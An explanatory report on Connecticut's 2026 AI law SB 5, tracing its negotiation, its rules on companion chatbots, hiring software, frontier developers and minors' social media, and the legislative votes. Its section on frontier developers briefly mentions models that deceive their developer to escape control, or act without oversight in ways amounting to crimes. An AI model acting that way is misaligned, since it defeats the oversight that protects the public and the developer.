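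SB 86 revived the sandbox and the proposal to publish state data that companies could use to build AI, both from the AI bill Lamont had failed to pass in 2025. Its rules for chatbots were new. Developers would have had to look for signs of mental distress, refer users to crisis services, and remind them at least every two hours that they were talking to an AI system, Hartford Business Journal reported. Chris Davis of the business lobby CBIA welcomed the sandbox.

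HB 5037 would have required social media companies to set safer defaults for minors, limit who could message them, and block notifications at certain times of day. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the bill's official history, lists 25 co-sponsors, all House members, whereas Lamont's 2025 AI bill had none. At least on children's safety, the governor had support in the chamber where Maroney's bills had died.

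Maroney and Attorney General William Tong presented their plans together at a press conference on February 5. CT Mirror (2026) reported that Tong's office had received close to 70 complaints under the state's privacy law in the past year, but that about a third involved companies or data that the law exempts. Those figures supported SB 4 more than SB 5. Both men talked mainly about children when they discussed AI. Maroney said, "We want innovation, but don't rush, because that's when you make mistakes."

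Tong's backing mattered because his office would have to enforce most of the rules. CT Mirror (2026) later listed his early support among the changes that allowed SB 5 to pass.

### Rules for named uses

Maroney's failed bills had started from the broad category of high-risk AI systems and put the same duties on everyone who built or used one. In December 2025, he said he now wanted to look at "more the use than the technology", according to CT Mirror (2026).

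The failed bills' definition of high-risk AI also depended on use. A program was high-risk if it helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. SB 5 instead named its subjects one at a time and gave each its own rules. Under SB 5, an employer who uses AI to rank applicants has a new duty to tell them about the software. A landlord who screens tenants with AI has no such duty, and neither does a finance company that scores car loan applicants, though both failed bills would have covered the finance company.

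The rules for frontier developers don't fit Maroney's description, because they apply to companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, regardless of how the models are used. But they affect only a few large companies.

Separate rules were also easier to negotiate. In 2024, a late change to the definition of a high-risk system altered the duties of lenders, landlords and employers all at once. In SB 5, Maroney could exempt more chatbots without changing the hiring rules, or give up one provision and keep the rest.

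Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican senator on the committee, told CT Mirror that lawmakers had tried to limit the effect on businesses. He said he was "definitely more supportive" of the 2026 legislation than of earlier versions. Davis called it "a more targeted approach", although CBIA still had concerns about SB 5.

Brianna January, formerly of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, called SB 5 "kind of a Frankenstein approach" because it tried to tackle so many things. The draft that went to the public hearing was 97 pages long and covered chatbot safety, teacher training and state economic planning.

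### The hearings and the committee votes

The committee heard HB 5037 on February 18, and SB 5 and SB 86 on March 4. Nicholas Menapace, a House Democrat who sponsored both SB 5 and HB 5037, said at the March hearing that innovation should not come "at the expense of the people who live in Connecticut", according to WSHU's *CT lawmakers consider AI regulation, online safety bills* (2026).

Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's economic development commissioner, also spoke in favor, a year after calling AI regulation "too early". He said the bill would strengthen AI governance and attract innovation, WSHU reported. The draft would have put a new Artificial Intelligence Policy Office inside his department.

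Lamont sent written testimony for SB 86. He wanted the sandbox to make Connecticut the region's most attractive state for AI development in insurance, finance and health services.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, asked the committee to advance only the parts of SB 5 on AI education and the workforce. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, wrote, "An unconstitutional law protects no one. A duplicative law confuses everyone." Critics who thought the bill duplicated existing law cited a February memo on AI from Tong's office as evidence that current state laws could already deal with violations. But Tong supported new legislation, and in May he said that state and federal law had not kept pace with AI.

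HB 5037 drew different opponents. According to CT Mirror (2026), parents, technology policy groups and digital rights organizations argued that decisions about children's social media belonged to families. Some also warned that platforms would have to check every user's age to identify minors, and so would collect more personal data even as SB 4 would limit such collection. Lawmakers answered that companies would have to delete the information right after each check. This reduced the risk but did not remove it, because platforms would still have to collect the information. The bill's supporters gained a new argument in March, when a Los Angeles jury found that the design of Meta's and Google's platforms endangered young people's mental health.

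The state's own costs were another problem. Lamont's budget had no money for the new duties the AI bills gave state agencies. O'Keefe told a hearing on SB 417, a separate bill to help small businesses use AI, that his department had neither the funds nor the staff to run the program. The Commerce Committee still approved the bill unanimously.

Three committees approved SB 5 in five weeks, according to its official history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). General Law approved a revised text on March 16, Judiciary approved the bill on April 10, and Appropriations approved it on April 17. The bill was on the Senate floor on April 21.

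### How the bills came together

By then the Senate had several AI bills on its calendar and about two weeks left in the session. On the morning of the Senate vote, Maroney told CT Mirror that time was running short and "we're trying to combine where we can". Lawmakers had split the subject into several bills to avoid another giant one, but they now merged much of it back into a single bill. CT Mirror judged the result close to the failed 2025 bill in scale and breadth.

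The separate proposals became one bill through strike-all amendments. The official history lists three: LCO 4063 and LCO 4261, which Maroney filed alone, and LCO 4418, which the Senate adopted. LCO stands for the Legislative Commissioners' Office, which drafts bills and amendments.

Some of the overlap with Lamont's bills predated the merger. The General Assembly's committee text, published on April 2, already included a plan for a sandbox and its own chatbot rules, although CT Mirror described the sandbox as an addition from SB 86. LCO 4063 then directed O'Keefe's department to contact other states about a shared program, in which a company's admission to one state's sandbox might count in another. This suited Lamont, who had wanted states to act together since 2024.

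The larger additions, which were not in LCO 4063, came with LCO 4261. It brought in social media rules from HB 5037, including limits on notifications and on personalized feeds. It also required the state's chief data officer to publish data useful for AI by January 1, 2028, as Lamont had proposed in SB 86.

The rule on chatbot reminders also changed. SB 86 proposed a reminder every two hours, and the committee's version of SB 5 proposed one every hour. The adopted text requires one every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. The rule applies only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a company can avoid the repeated reminders by keeping a written notice on screen.

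### The hiring rules

The merged bill also took in a provision on hiring software from the Labor and Public Employees Committee, which had approved its own bill on the subject, SB 435. That bill would have required employers to disclose their use of such tools and let workers and applicants request information about how the tools had assessed them. SB 5 already had rules on this. The adopted text requires employers to give notice before a decision and state the kinds of personal data involved, but it omits SB 435's right to request information about the assessment.

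The bill had lost other protections for applicants by this point. WSHU reported that the version at the March hearing would have let applicants appeal if they suspected discrimination, but the adopted text does not include that right.

According to the bill's statement of purpose, the committee's draft would have made certain uses of hiring software an unlawful discriminatory practice. By LCO 4261, the bill instead said that an employer accused of discrimination could not use the software as a defense. If the employer had tested the software for bias, a court or the state's civil rights commission could consider the quality and results of those tests.

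SB 5 requires employers to tell applicants about the software used in hiring and leaves the rest to existing discrimination law. Lamont had proposed nearly the same rule in his 2025 bill, which helps explain how he could accept rules on hiring in 2026. The 2024 bill would have ordered employers to look for hidden bias. SB 5 does not, though employers now have a reason to test their software for bias because the results may help them in court.

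### From LCO 4261 to LCO 4418

The last round of changes, in LCO 4418, left the hiring sections almost unchanged but made the chatbot rules less strict for companies.

| | LCO 4261, Maroney's version | LCO 4418, the version adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue over the rules protecting minors from chatbots | The attorney general, users, and the parents of minors | The attorney general alone |
| What a company must do to protect minors | Take "reasonable measures" | Take measures that meet or exceed industry standards |
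| Business chatbots exempt from the companion rules | Those that do not build a relationship and emotional attachment | Those that companies do not market as companions |
| Value of approval by an outside safety reviewer | Proof that a company met its duty of care | Evidence in some private lawsuits only |

The right to sue was the most important loss for families. If a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to harm himself, LCO 4261 would have let his parents sue for compensation and punitive damages over a violation of the new rules, and the attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 for each violation. Under LCO 4418, the parents have to sue under other laws or persuade the attorney general to act. The change also removed a risk that businesses had fought since 2024, when CBIA objected to even an indirect route for private claims.

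Both drafts treat a violation of the social media rules as an unfair trade practice, but neither limits enforcement of those rules to the attorney general, as LCO 4418 does for chatbots and hiring. Read literally, the drafts might allow private lawsuits over the social media rules, which came from the governor's bill.

The change to the business exemption also affects which chatbots count as companions. Suppose a bank's customer-service chatbot remembers its customers and chats so warmly that a lonely customer grows attached to it. LCO 4261 would probably have treated it as a companion. LCO 4418 exempts it as long as it sticks to business tasks and the bank does not market it as a companion. The adopted version also exempts tools that stick to a narrow topic, unless their main function is to discuss mental health, and companies that supply a model but don't control how another business uses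 it.

Lawmakers had already softened the chatbot rules once. The committee's text would have barred a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot was capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance, among other things. Since a determined user can get many chatbots to say almost anything, this might have kept minors off them altogether. California's governor had vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025 over a similar worry. From LCO 4063 on, whether a company could offer a companion to minors depended on what it had done to prevent the harm.

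LCO 4063 also softened the rules for frontier developers. The committee's text required large developers to give their staff an anonymous channel for safety warnings, investigate those warnings, and immediately eliminate any danger they confirmed. LCO 4063 kept the channel but dropped the requirement to eliminate the danger.

The drafts became tougher on companies in one respect, by reducing the legal protection they could get through certification. LCO 4063 would have created a trial program, run by Attorney General Tong, in which outside organizations certified AI companies. Certified companies would have been immune from civil and administrative liability for the risks that the certification covered, which could have prevented Tong's office from suing them. LCO 4261 moved the program to the Department of Consumer Protection and replaced the immunity with a rule that certification was proof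 of due care. LCO 4418 reduced the protection again, so that certification counts as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage and gives no protection against the attorney general.

The redrafted bill gave Tong's office more power than the committee's version, under which the consumer protection commissioner would have shared enforcement. CT Mirror did not report who asked for these changes, so it is unclear whether Tong won them or Maroney preferred a single enforcer, as in the 2022 privacy law.

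The adopted text gave O'Keefe's department less to do. It has no AI policy office, and it assigns the Office of Higher Education a program on AI cooperation that the committee's draft had assigned to O'Keefe. Limited funding may explain both changes, since O'Keefe had complained of too little money and staff for SB 417. Agencies must carry out many of the remaining projects with money they already have.

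Twenty-four Democratic senators and four House Democrats put their names on LCO 4418. They included Gary Winfield, who had criticized the 2025 bill for dropping its rules on discrimination.

### What stayed outside

Sexually explicit deepfakes, which the 2024 bill had covered, went into a separate bill, HB 5312, and LCO 4418 has no section on them. The subject was less urgent after the ban in the 2025 budget.

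SB 4 also remained separate. Its privacy provisions were among the main sticking points in April, according to CT Mirror, so adding them to SB 5 could have reduced its support. When the House passed SB 5 on May 1, five days before the session had to end, SB 4 was still awaiting a vote, which CT Mirror expected to take place.

### Why a veto became costly

Connecticut's governor can strike individual items from a spending bill but must sign or veto any other bill as a whole. Once SB 5 contained Lamont's social media rules, chatbot protections and sandbox, he could not veto Maroney's hiring and frontier rules without losing them too. With little time left in the session, he could not count on passing his proposals separately.

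Lamont seems to have agreed willingly to combine the proposals. CT Mirror reported that he and Maroney had reached a deal, and interpreted the amendments as a sign that the governor was willing to tie his own legislation to Maroney's. Both men made concessions. Lamont got his proposals into a bill that put few duties on most local businesses. Including them gave the governor a reason to sign Maroney's bill, but it also brought Maroney opposition from critics of HB 5037, who did not object to his hiring rules.

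Statements from Lamont's office became more favorable as the bill advanced. In January, Lamont said he wanted Washington to set the rules: "Not heavy-handed, but guardrails." On the day of the Senate vote, his spokeswoman, Cathryn Vaulman, said the bill "provides helpful clarity and promotes user safety in specific use cases". She expressed approval without promising that Lamont would sign the bill, and her phrase "specific use cases" was close to Maroney's description of his new method.

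On May 1, the day of the House vote, Vaulman called the provisions "commonsense protections that reflect our values as a state" and said Lamont looked forward to signing the bill. She spoke mostly about children and parents, but added that workers should not have to fear "discrimination or displacement by AI". In 2024, another spokeswoman had answered the same concern by pointing out that discrimination in hiring was already illegal.

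It is harder to tell how far O'Keefe changed his mind. In March he supported the kind of bill he had resisted in 2025, but the remarks WSHU reported were about talent, partnerships and the state's competitiveness, all of which he had always wanted. He may have come to accept regulation, or he may have accepted this bill because it regulated less and promoted AI more.

Lamont was also about to run for a third term, which could have influenced him, since protecting children online is easier to campaign on than vetoing a bill that does so. But CT Mirror's account of the deal does not mention the election, and Lamont's office did not give it as a reason.

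The deal also met the condition Speaker Ritter had set a year earlier, that the Senate first agree with the administration on its bill. On May 1, House Majority Leader Jason Rojas told reporters that SB 5 was a priority, and the House took it up that afternoon.

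## What SB 5 requires, compared with the earlier bills

The bill that the House took up on May 1 covers many subjects besides chatbots and hiring. Its final text, published by the Connecticut General Assembly, has 39 sections, 16 of which deal with companies and employers. The others create courses, studies and pilot programs, or change the rules for state agencies.

Attorney General William Tong enforces most of the bill's rules for companies. Breaking one usually counts as an unfair trade practice under state consumer protection law, but individuals cannot sue over it. Workers can still bring their own discrimination complaints, and the social media rules do not clearly exclude private suits.

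The provisions start on seven different dates:

| Start date | What starts |
|---|---|
| May 27, 2026, when Lamont signed | University of Connecticut study of AI and jobs; science advisers for legislative leaders; technology fellow for the attorney general; health AI competition; AI in the state's economic plan |
| July 1, 2026 | AI academy; working group; computer science and AI in schools and teacher training; workforce and university programs |
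| October 1, 2026 | Subscription notices; whistleblower rules for frontier developers; marking of AI-made content; layoff disclosures; discrimination rule for hiring software; new rules for state agencies |
| January 1, 2027 | AI companion rules; anonymous reporting channels at large frontier developers; publicity for the academy |
| July 1, 2027 | Pilot for outside verification of AI models; sandbox plan; review of state data |
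| October 1, 2027 | Notices about hiring software |
| January 1, 2028 | Social media rules for minors |

### AI companions

The companion rules apply to anyone who provides or operates an AI companion for personal use in Connecticut. A companion is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, responds in a humanlike way and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably qualifies if it remembers its users and discusses whatever they raise, even if its maker does not market it as a companion.

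SB 5 exempts business chatbots and narrow tools. It also exempts game characters that can discuss only the game, smart speakers that do not build relationships, classroom tools tied to a curriculum, and health care tools that do not act human.

The operator of every companion must have a safety protocol and post it online. The protocol must use evidence-based methods to detect when a user clearly expresses a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The companion must then refer the user to help, including the 988 suicide hotline. If the user expresses such a risk again, the companion must refer them to mental health services in line with clinical best practices. The protocol must also keep the companion from encouraging suicide, self-harm or imminent violence.

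The protocol protects adults as well as minors, but only if they express the danger clearly. A user who tells an AI companion that relatives are plotting against him has not clearly expressed a risk of violence, so SB 5 does not require a response. The Greenwich lawsuit describes delusions of roughly this kind.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. If a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, the operator must give users the notices and reminders that lawmakers settled on in April.

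SB 5 does not ban companions for minors outright. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it may provide a companion only if its safeguards meet or exceed industry standards. The safeguards must prevent the companion from:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or illegal use of alcohol or drugs
- engaging in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction
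- discouraging the minor from seeking help from a professional or another suitable adult
- offering mental health services, unless its makers designed it for that purpose and follow clinical best practices, among other conditions
- manipulating the minor into staying longer, for example through excessive praise, feigned loneliness or a request to buy something to keep the relationship going

The operator must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings.

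A company therefore cannot offer minors a companion designed for romance, but it can offer them a general one with adequate safeguards. What counts as adequate is unclear because SB 5 does not name the industry standards, and companies that write their own could set them low.

SB 5 does not require operators of AI companions to check users' ages. An operator does not violate the limits on a companion's behavior if it had reason to believe, before providing the companion, that the user was an adult. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date may get the adult version, and that date might protect the operator even if she later says something that suggests she is a minor, such as mentioning her homework.

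Only Attorney General Tong can enforce these rules. SB 5 expressly bars private suits over the safety protocol and the notices. The section on minors has no express bar, so a family might try to sue, but it still gives enforcement "solely" to the attorney general.

### Hiring software

The hiring rules cover what SB 5 calls *automated employment-related decision technology*, which processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The earlier bills covered only AI systems, but this technology does not have to be AI. For example, a simple formula that scores applicants by their years of experience could count.

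The rules apply to decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline, firing, training and the terms of employment. They exclude minor changes to someone's work and decisions about safety, scheduling or "productivity monitoring". The exception for productivity monitoring could cause disputes. An employer that fires a warehouse worker because software recorded her as slow might argue that the exception covers the firing.

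From October 1, 2027, the vendor and the employer have separate duties:

- A vendor that sold or marketed its software for employment decisions must give the employer the information it needs for its notices. It can also agree by contract to give the notices itself.
- An employer must tell applicants and workers when they are interacting with such software, for example a program that interviews them, unless this is obvious.
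- Before a decision, the employer must give the person a written notice. It must state the software's trade name and purpose, the nature of the decision, the categories and sources of personal data, how the software will assess the data, and how to contact the employer.

Companies can withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they are doing so and why. SB 5 requires notice but not consent, and applicants have no right to refuse the software. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) had listed rules requiring both notice and consent among the common kinds of state AI legislation.

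The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis could mislead employers about the written notice. According to the analysis, the employer must provide the listed information "if the decision is not adverse". The law has no such condition, and the condition would make little sense because the notice comes before the decision.

An employer may find it hard to know when it must give notice. Under SB 5, a substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision, but the employer has to give notice before the decision, when it cannot yet know whether the software will alter the outcome. A cautious employer will probably notify everyone, while another might claim that its recruiters would have made the same choices anyway. The earlier bills avoided part of this problem by covering any AI output that was capable of changing the outcome.

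It is unclear whether SB 5 covers older software. The law defines deploying software as putting it "into use", so an employer might claim that a program it adopted in 2026 is exempt. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis instead refers to an employer that "uses" the software on or after October 1, 2027. This reading is more sensible because otherwise employers could avoid the rules by adopting software early.

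Tong may give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, but he does not have to. This option applies only to violations through the end of 2027, three months after the duties start.

The rule that software is no defense against a discrimination complaint took effect on October 1, 2026, a year before the notices begin. When the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities or a court considers an employer's bias testing, it may also look at how the employer responded to the results. Testing can therefore count against an employer that found a problem and ignored it. The rule covers employers and their agents, but lawmakers did not add it to the separate ban on discrimination by employment agencies.

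### Layoff notices

Federal law requires employers to give notice before plant closings and mass layoffs. Since October 1, 2026, an employer that sends such a notice to Connecticut's Labor Department must also disclose whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI "or another technological change". The 2025 bill had the same rule.

The wording limits what the state will learn. Unless the department's form separates AI from other technology, an employer could answer "yes" because of a new conveyor belt. Employers do not have to estimate how many jobs AI replaced, and the section sets no penalty for a false answer.

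Lawmakers seem to have known that they needed better data. The University of Connecticut must report by January 1, 2027, on how to track job losses linked to AI and how AI may affect entry-level jobs, women and groups underrepresented in the workforce.

### Frontier developers

SB 5 defines a frontier developer as a company doing business in Connecticut that trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

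The rules protect employees who report a *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

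Most of the protections are for employees whose job is to assess or manage such dangers, including models that deceive their developer to escape its control. Since October 1, 2026, frontier developers may not have policies or contracts that allow retaliation against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public. Developers must also inform these employees of their rights. They may not have rules that penalize any employee for activity already protected by the state's general whistleblower law, such as reporting suspected crimes to the authorities.

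By January 1, 2027, large developers must give these safety employees a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

These rules have several weaknesses. SB 5 bans policies and contracts that permit retaliation, but it does not expressly ban a manager from retaliating when no such policy or contract exists. The reports stay inside the company unless an employee goes to the authorities. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Tong can also ask a court to order the company to comply, which could matter more than the fine because the company cannot suspend the order by appealing.

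Unlike California's 2025 law, SB 5 does not require developers to publish safety protocols. A company that already follows California's law will probably have little to change.

### Marked content and subscriptions

Since October 1, 2026, companies whose public AI systems generate images, audio or video for more than one million users a month have had to embed *provenance data* in the results. This hidden information describes where a file came from and how it was altered, and it must let people assess whether the company's AI made or substantially changed the file. The company must make the data as hard to remove as is commercially and technically reasonable.

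The rule exempts systems sold to businesses. It also doesn't cover text or developers with fewer users, both of which the marking rule in the 2024 bill covered, according to Rice's summary.

SB 5 also regulates paid AI subscriptions, which neither earlier Senate-passed bill did. Before charging a customer, the provider must disclose any limits on use and whether it can reduce or withdraw features at its own discretion. For example, a chatbot company that slows the service after a certain number of messages must tell subscribers about the limit before they pay. The customer must also accept the terms in writing.

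This rule could apply to much more than chatbots. It covers any product that "uses or incorporates" AI, and the definition of AI includes systems that generate recommendations. Read literally, it would cover a music service that suggests songs. A provider also needs written acceptance before a renewal, which would be awkward for a monthly subscription. Tong may well focus on services that customers buy for their AI, but the text does not limit him to those.

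### Minors' social media feeds

From January 1, 2028, social media companies need a parent's consent to show a minor a feed based on the minor's personal data or past activity. Minors can still search, follow particular accounts and see posts from them. Companies cannot charge more or offer a worse service because of this requirement.

Even with consent, the default settings limit a minor to one hour of personalized feeds a day and block notifications about those feeds between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Only the minor's connections can see or respond to the minor's posts or exchange messages with the minor. Parents can choose different settings. Another default blocks "sensitive content", but SB 5 defines this as content that already violates the platform's standards, so this setting may add little protection.

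To show personalized feeds without parental consent, a company generally has to use reasonable methods to determine that a user is not a minor. If it tries and still cannot tell, it must presume the user is an adult unless it actually knows otherwise, so the limits will miss some minors.

Platforms must show a health warning to everyone except users they have reasonably determined to be adults. It fills at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds when someone first opens the platform each day, and the user cannot dismiss it. A smaller warning follows after three hours of use and every hour after that. Adults who want to avoid the warnings will have a reason to prove their age.

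Each year from March 2028, companies must publish how many users they had, how many had parental consent, how many had the default settings on, and how long people of different ages spent on the platform. The first report covers 2027, before the consent rules and default settings take effect, so it may serve mainly as a baseline.

### Outside verification and the sandbox

The verification pilot runs from July 1, 2027, to June 30, 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent organizations to check whether AI models follow best practices for preventing harm. Each applicant must name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure them and avoid conflicts of interest.

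If one of these organizations verifies that a companion has adequate safeguards against encouraging self-harm, and a family later sues over an injury, the company could show the court the verification unless it had acted recklessly, misled the organization or failed to make a correction the organization required. The state can remove an organization if a model it verified causes the harm the organization was checking for and the organization's methods were at fault. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028.

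SB 5 requires the economic development department to recommend legislation to set up the sandbox by January 1, 2028. No company can enter the sandbox until the legislature passes another law. The 2025 bill had a similar plan, with a deadline two years earlier.

### Training and the state's own use of AI

SB 5 requires the Connecticut AI Academy to open at Charter Oak State College by December 31, 2026. It must offer online courses for workers, teachers, small businesses and people aged 13 to 20. From 2027, the Labor Department will tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy, and other agencies will tell public housing residents, small businesses and parents. Public schools must teach computer science, including AI.

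The state's universities will hold AI research meetings, match students with companies and plan shared access to powerful computers.

State agencies face stricter rules than most companies. Since October 1, 2026, an agency that buys AI has had to post its impact assessment online at least 60 days before using the system. Agencies must also follow state AI policies when they use AI to deliver public benefits or in ways that materially affect people's rights or safety. The yearly inventory must now include each system's known risks and whether it can access personal information.

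A new working group must recommend further laws by February 1, 2027. Its subjects include general-purpose models, a possible technology court, and who should be liable when an AI agent acts for a small business. The group has 16 voting members, including two from labor organizations, which had no reserved votes in the 2023 group. Representatives of AI-related industries and small businesses hold eight of those votes, enough to block any recommendation if they all oppose it.

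### The three bills side by side

For the 2024 and 2025 bills, the comparison uses the versions that passed the Senate.

| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly for most deployers | None | State agencies only |
| Decisions covered | Criminal justice, education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | Education, employment, lending, government services, housing, legal services | Employment |
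| Notice | Before the decision, with reasons after a refusal | Before the decision, with reasons after a refusal | Before the decision only |
| Appeal to a human | Any unfavorable decision, if technically feasible | Only decisions based on wrong data, if technically feasible | None |
| Chatbots | Disclose that they are AI | Disclose that they are AI | Disclosure and safety rules for companions; disclosure for hiring software |
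| Frontier developers | No specific rules | No specific rules | Whistleblower protection and internal reporting |

### A rejected job applicant under each bill

Suppose a hotel company with 200 employees receives 500 applications for a manager's job. It scores the résumés with a program it bought and hasn't modified. A recruiter reads only the 40 highest-scoring résumés. One woman's résumé scores too low for the recruiter to read, and the company rejects her.

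The program might have misread the dates on her résumé and treated a job she still holds as one she left years ago. Or it might have read the dates correctly but lowered her score for a three-year gap when she was raising a child. Penalizing such gaps would probably hurt women more often than men.

The 2024 bill would have addressed both problems. The vendor would have had to tell the hotel company about foreseeable bias, and the hotel company would have had to look for it in a yearly impact assessment. A careful assessment could have found the problem with career gaps before the woman applied. After rejecting her, the company would have had to give her the main reason and let her correct her data. She could have appealed in either case, whether the program had misread the dates or penalized the gap.

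Under the 2025 bill, the company would have had to tell her in advance that it was using AI. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's text, it would also have had to explain the rejection in plain language, including how the program contributed and what type of data it used. She could have corrected the misread dates and appealed, but she could not have appealed over the career gap, because that data was accurate. The bill would not have required anyone to check whether the program penalized women.

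SB 5 will give her more information before the decision than the 2025 bill would have, but less afterward. From October 2027, the hotel company will have to tell her the program's name, what data it uses and how it assesses that data. After rejecting her, the company will not have to give a reason, correct the dates or have a person reconsider, and SB 5 gives her no way to find out that the program misread her résumé.

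She has a better chance if the problem is the career gap. The notice might mention employment history, which could lead her to suspect that the gap counted against her. She could then file a complaint with the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, and the company could not blame the program. But she would have to suspect discrimination first, and she could learn little from one rejection about how the program treats other women.

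SB 5 covers some employers that the 2025 bill would have exempted, such as hospitals and federal contractors. Its hiring rules also have no exemption for small companies.

### Whether SB 5 is narrower

SB 5's rules on decisions about people are narrower than those in both earlier bills. They cover only employment, one of the nine areas in the 2024 bill, and omit that bill's duty of care, which the Senate had already removed from the 2025 bill. Unlike the 2025 bill, SB 5 gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation, correction or appeal.

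Even SB 5's chatbot rules are narrower in one way. Both earlier bills would have required disclosure that a store's customer-service chatbot was AI, unless this was obvious. SB 5 requires disclosure only for AI companions that people could mistake for humans and for software that interacts with workers and job applicants.

SB 5 addresses the safety of AI companions, whistleblowers at frontier developers, subscription terms, minors' social media feeds and outside verification, none of which the earlier Senate-passed bills covered. Its layoff disclosures, sandbox plan, academy and working group were all in the 2025 bill, and the 2024 bill already had a rule on marking AI-made content.

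Some of the new rules are also stricter than anything in the 2025 bill. That bill mainly required companies to disclose and explain their use of AI. SB 5 requires operators of AI companions to prevent certain behavior, and it limits how social media companies can design their services for minors.

SB 5 also adapts less easily to new uses of AI. The 2024 bill would have applied to any new AI system that helped make an important decision in one of its nine areas. Under SB 5, lawmakers will have to pass another bill to cover a new kind of tenant screening or loan scoring.

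## The 2026 votes and the objections to the bill

The Senate passed SB 5 on April 21, 2026, and the House passed it on May 1. Every Democrat who voted supported the bill, and so did about two-thirds of the Republicans in each chamber.

| | Senate, April 21 | House, May 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 25 yes | 99 yes, 3 absent |
| Republicans | 7 yes, 4 no | 32 yes, 17 no |
| Total | 32–4 | 131–17 |

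The four senators who voted no were Rob Sampson, Tony Hwang, Eric Berthel and Ryan Fazio, according to Keating's *CT adding artificial intelligence regulations* (2026). The same four had opposed the 2025 bill, which passed the Senate by the same margin. LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026) records no absences, so the other seven Republican senators all voted yes, including John Kissel, who had said the 2024 bill would create a "nanny state".

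In the House, only Republicans voted no, but 32 of the 49 Republicans voted yes, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote for SB-5 Roll Call Number 176* (2026). Those 32 included Vincent Candelora, the minority leader, who had argued a year earlier that a single state cannot regulate AI. The three absent members were all Democrats who had co-sponsored the bill.

Democrats could have passed SB 5 alone, since it needed only 75 House votes, but a filibuster so close to the deadline could still have hurt other bills. The debate took about three hours.

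The General Law Committee approved SB 5 21–0, compared with 17–4 for the 2025 bill. The votes were closer in the Judiciary Committee (33–7) and the Appropriations Committee (41–12). The number of House co-sponsors rose from 22 in 2025 to 45. Only one co-sponsor, Tom Delnicki, was a Republican.

### Cicarella and Rutigliano

The two senior Republicans on the General Law Committee both supported the bill. Paul Cicarella spent most of the first hour of the Senate debate asking Maroney to explain it. In the House, David Rutigliano did the same, putting his questions to Gary Turco, a Democrat from Newington. Other members could learn from these exchanges what was in the long and technical bill.

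CT Mirror reported that Cicarella, who had opposed the 2025 bill until Maroney weakened it, told senators that SB 5 "will do more good than any negative".

Rutigliano had warned in 2024 that regulation could scare companies away from Connecticut. In 2026 he told the House, "This isn't overbearing, we're not stifling innovation." He called the bill "a good first step" and "certainly not perfect", Keating reported. Of the rules for young people, he said he fully supported the tools for parents and the age verification, according to Connecticut House Republicans' *Rep. Rutigliano Joins Governor Lamont for Signing of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

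Senators mostly debated what the bill would do to businesses, while House members talked more about the need to regulate AI, according to CT Mirror. Some House Republicans sounded more worried about AI than the bill's sponsors did, including Joe Hoxha of Bristol and Thomas O'Dea of New Canaan, who both voted yes. Hoxha called AI a monster that "will take us over one day" if people do not control it. "AI frankly petrifies me," said O'Dea, who was concerned about jobs.

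### A text that arrived on the day of the vote

Maroney introduced the final 71-page amendment on the afternoon of the Senate vote. "I just got this bill," Sampson said that evening. He thought it was the third or fourth strike-all amendment in about 24 hours, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026) lists three.

Henri Martin of Bristol voted for the bill but made a related complaint shortly before the debate. He said there was "so much to the bill" and suggested that lawmakers "really keep it simple".

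The complaint about timing was fair, because the last draft made important changes, such as removing parents' right to sue over the chatbot rules for minors. IBTimes UK reported after the House vote that parents could sue, so the change evidently confused people outside the Capitol too.

Sampson also complained about how Democrats ran the Senate in general. CT Mirror reported that at the end of the session he called the process "a travesty" because senators had so little time to examine a 73-section elections bill.

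Supporters relied on Cicarella's hour of questions to explain the new text, and Maroney pointed to how little time was left in the session. Neither fully addressed the concern of a senator who wanted to check the wording. This was much less of a problem in the House, which had ten days to read the Senate's text and adopted it without changes.

### Whether to leave AI to Congress

Stephen Harding, the Senate minority leader, said he feared writing a law for a state of 4 million people on a technology that was "evolving by literally the second". "This should be done at the federal level," he said. In Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Sen. Sampson Questions Wisdom of S.B. 5 as Bureaucratic Overreach* (2026), Sampson also called AI "a national issue" that needed consistent federal treatment instead of "heavy-handed state mandates".

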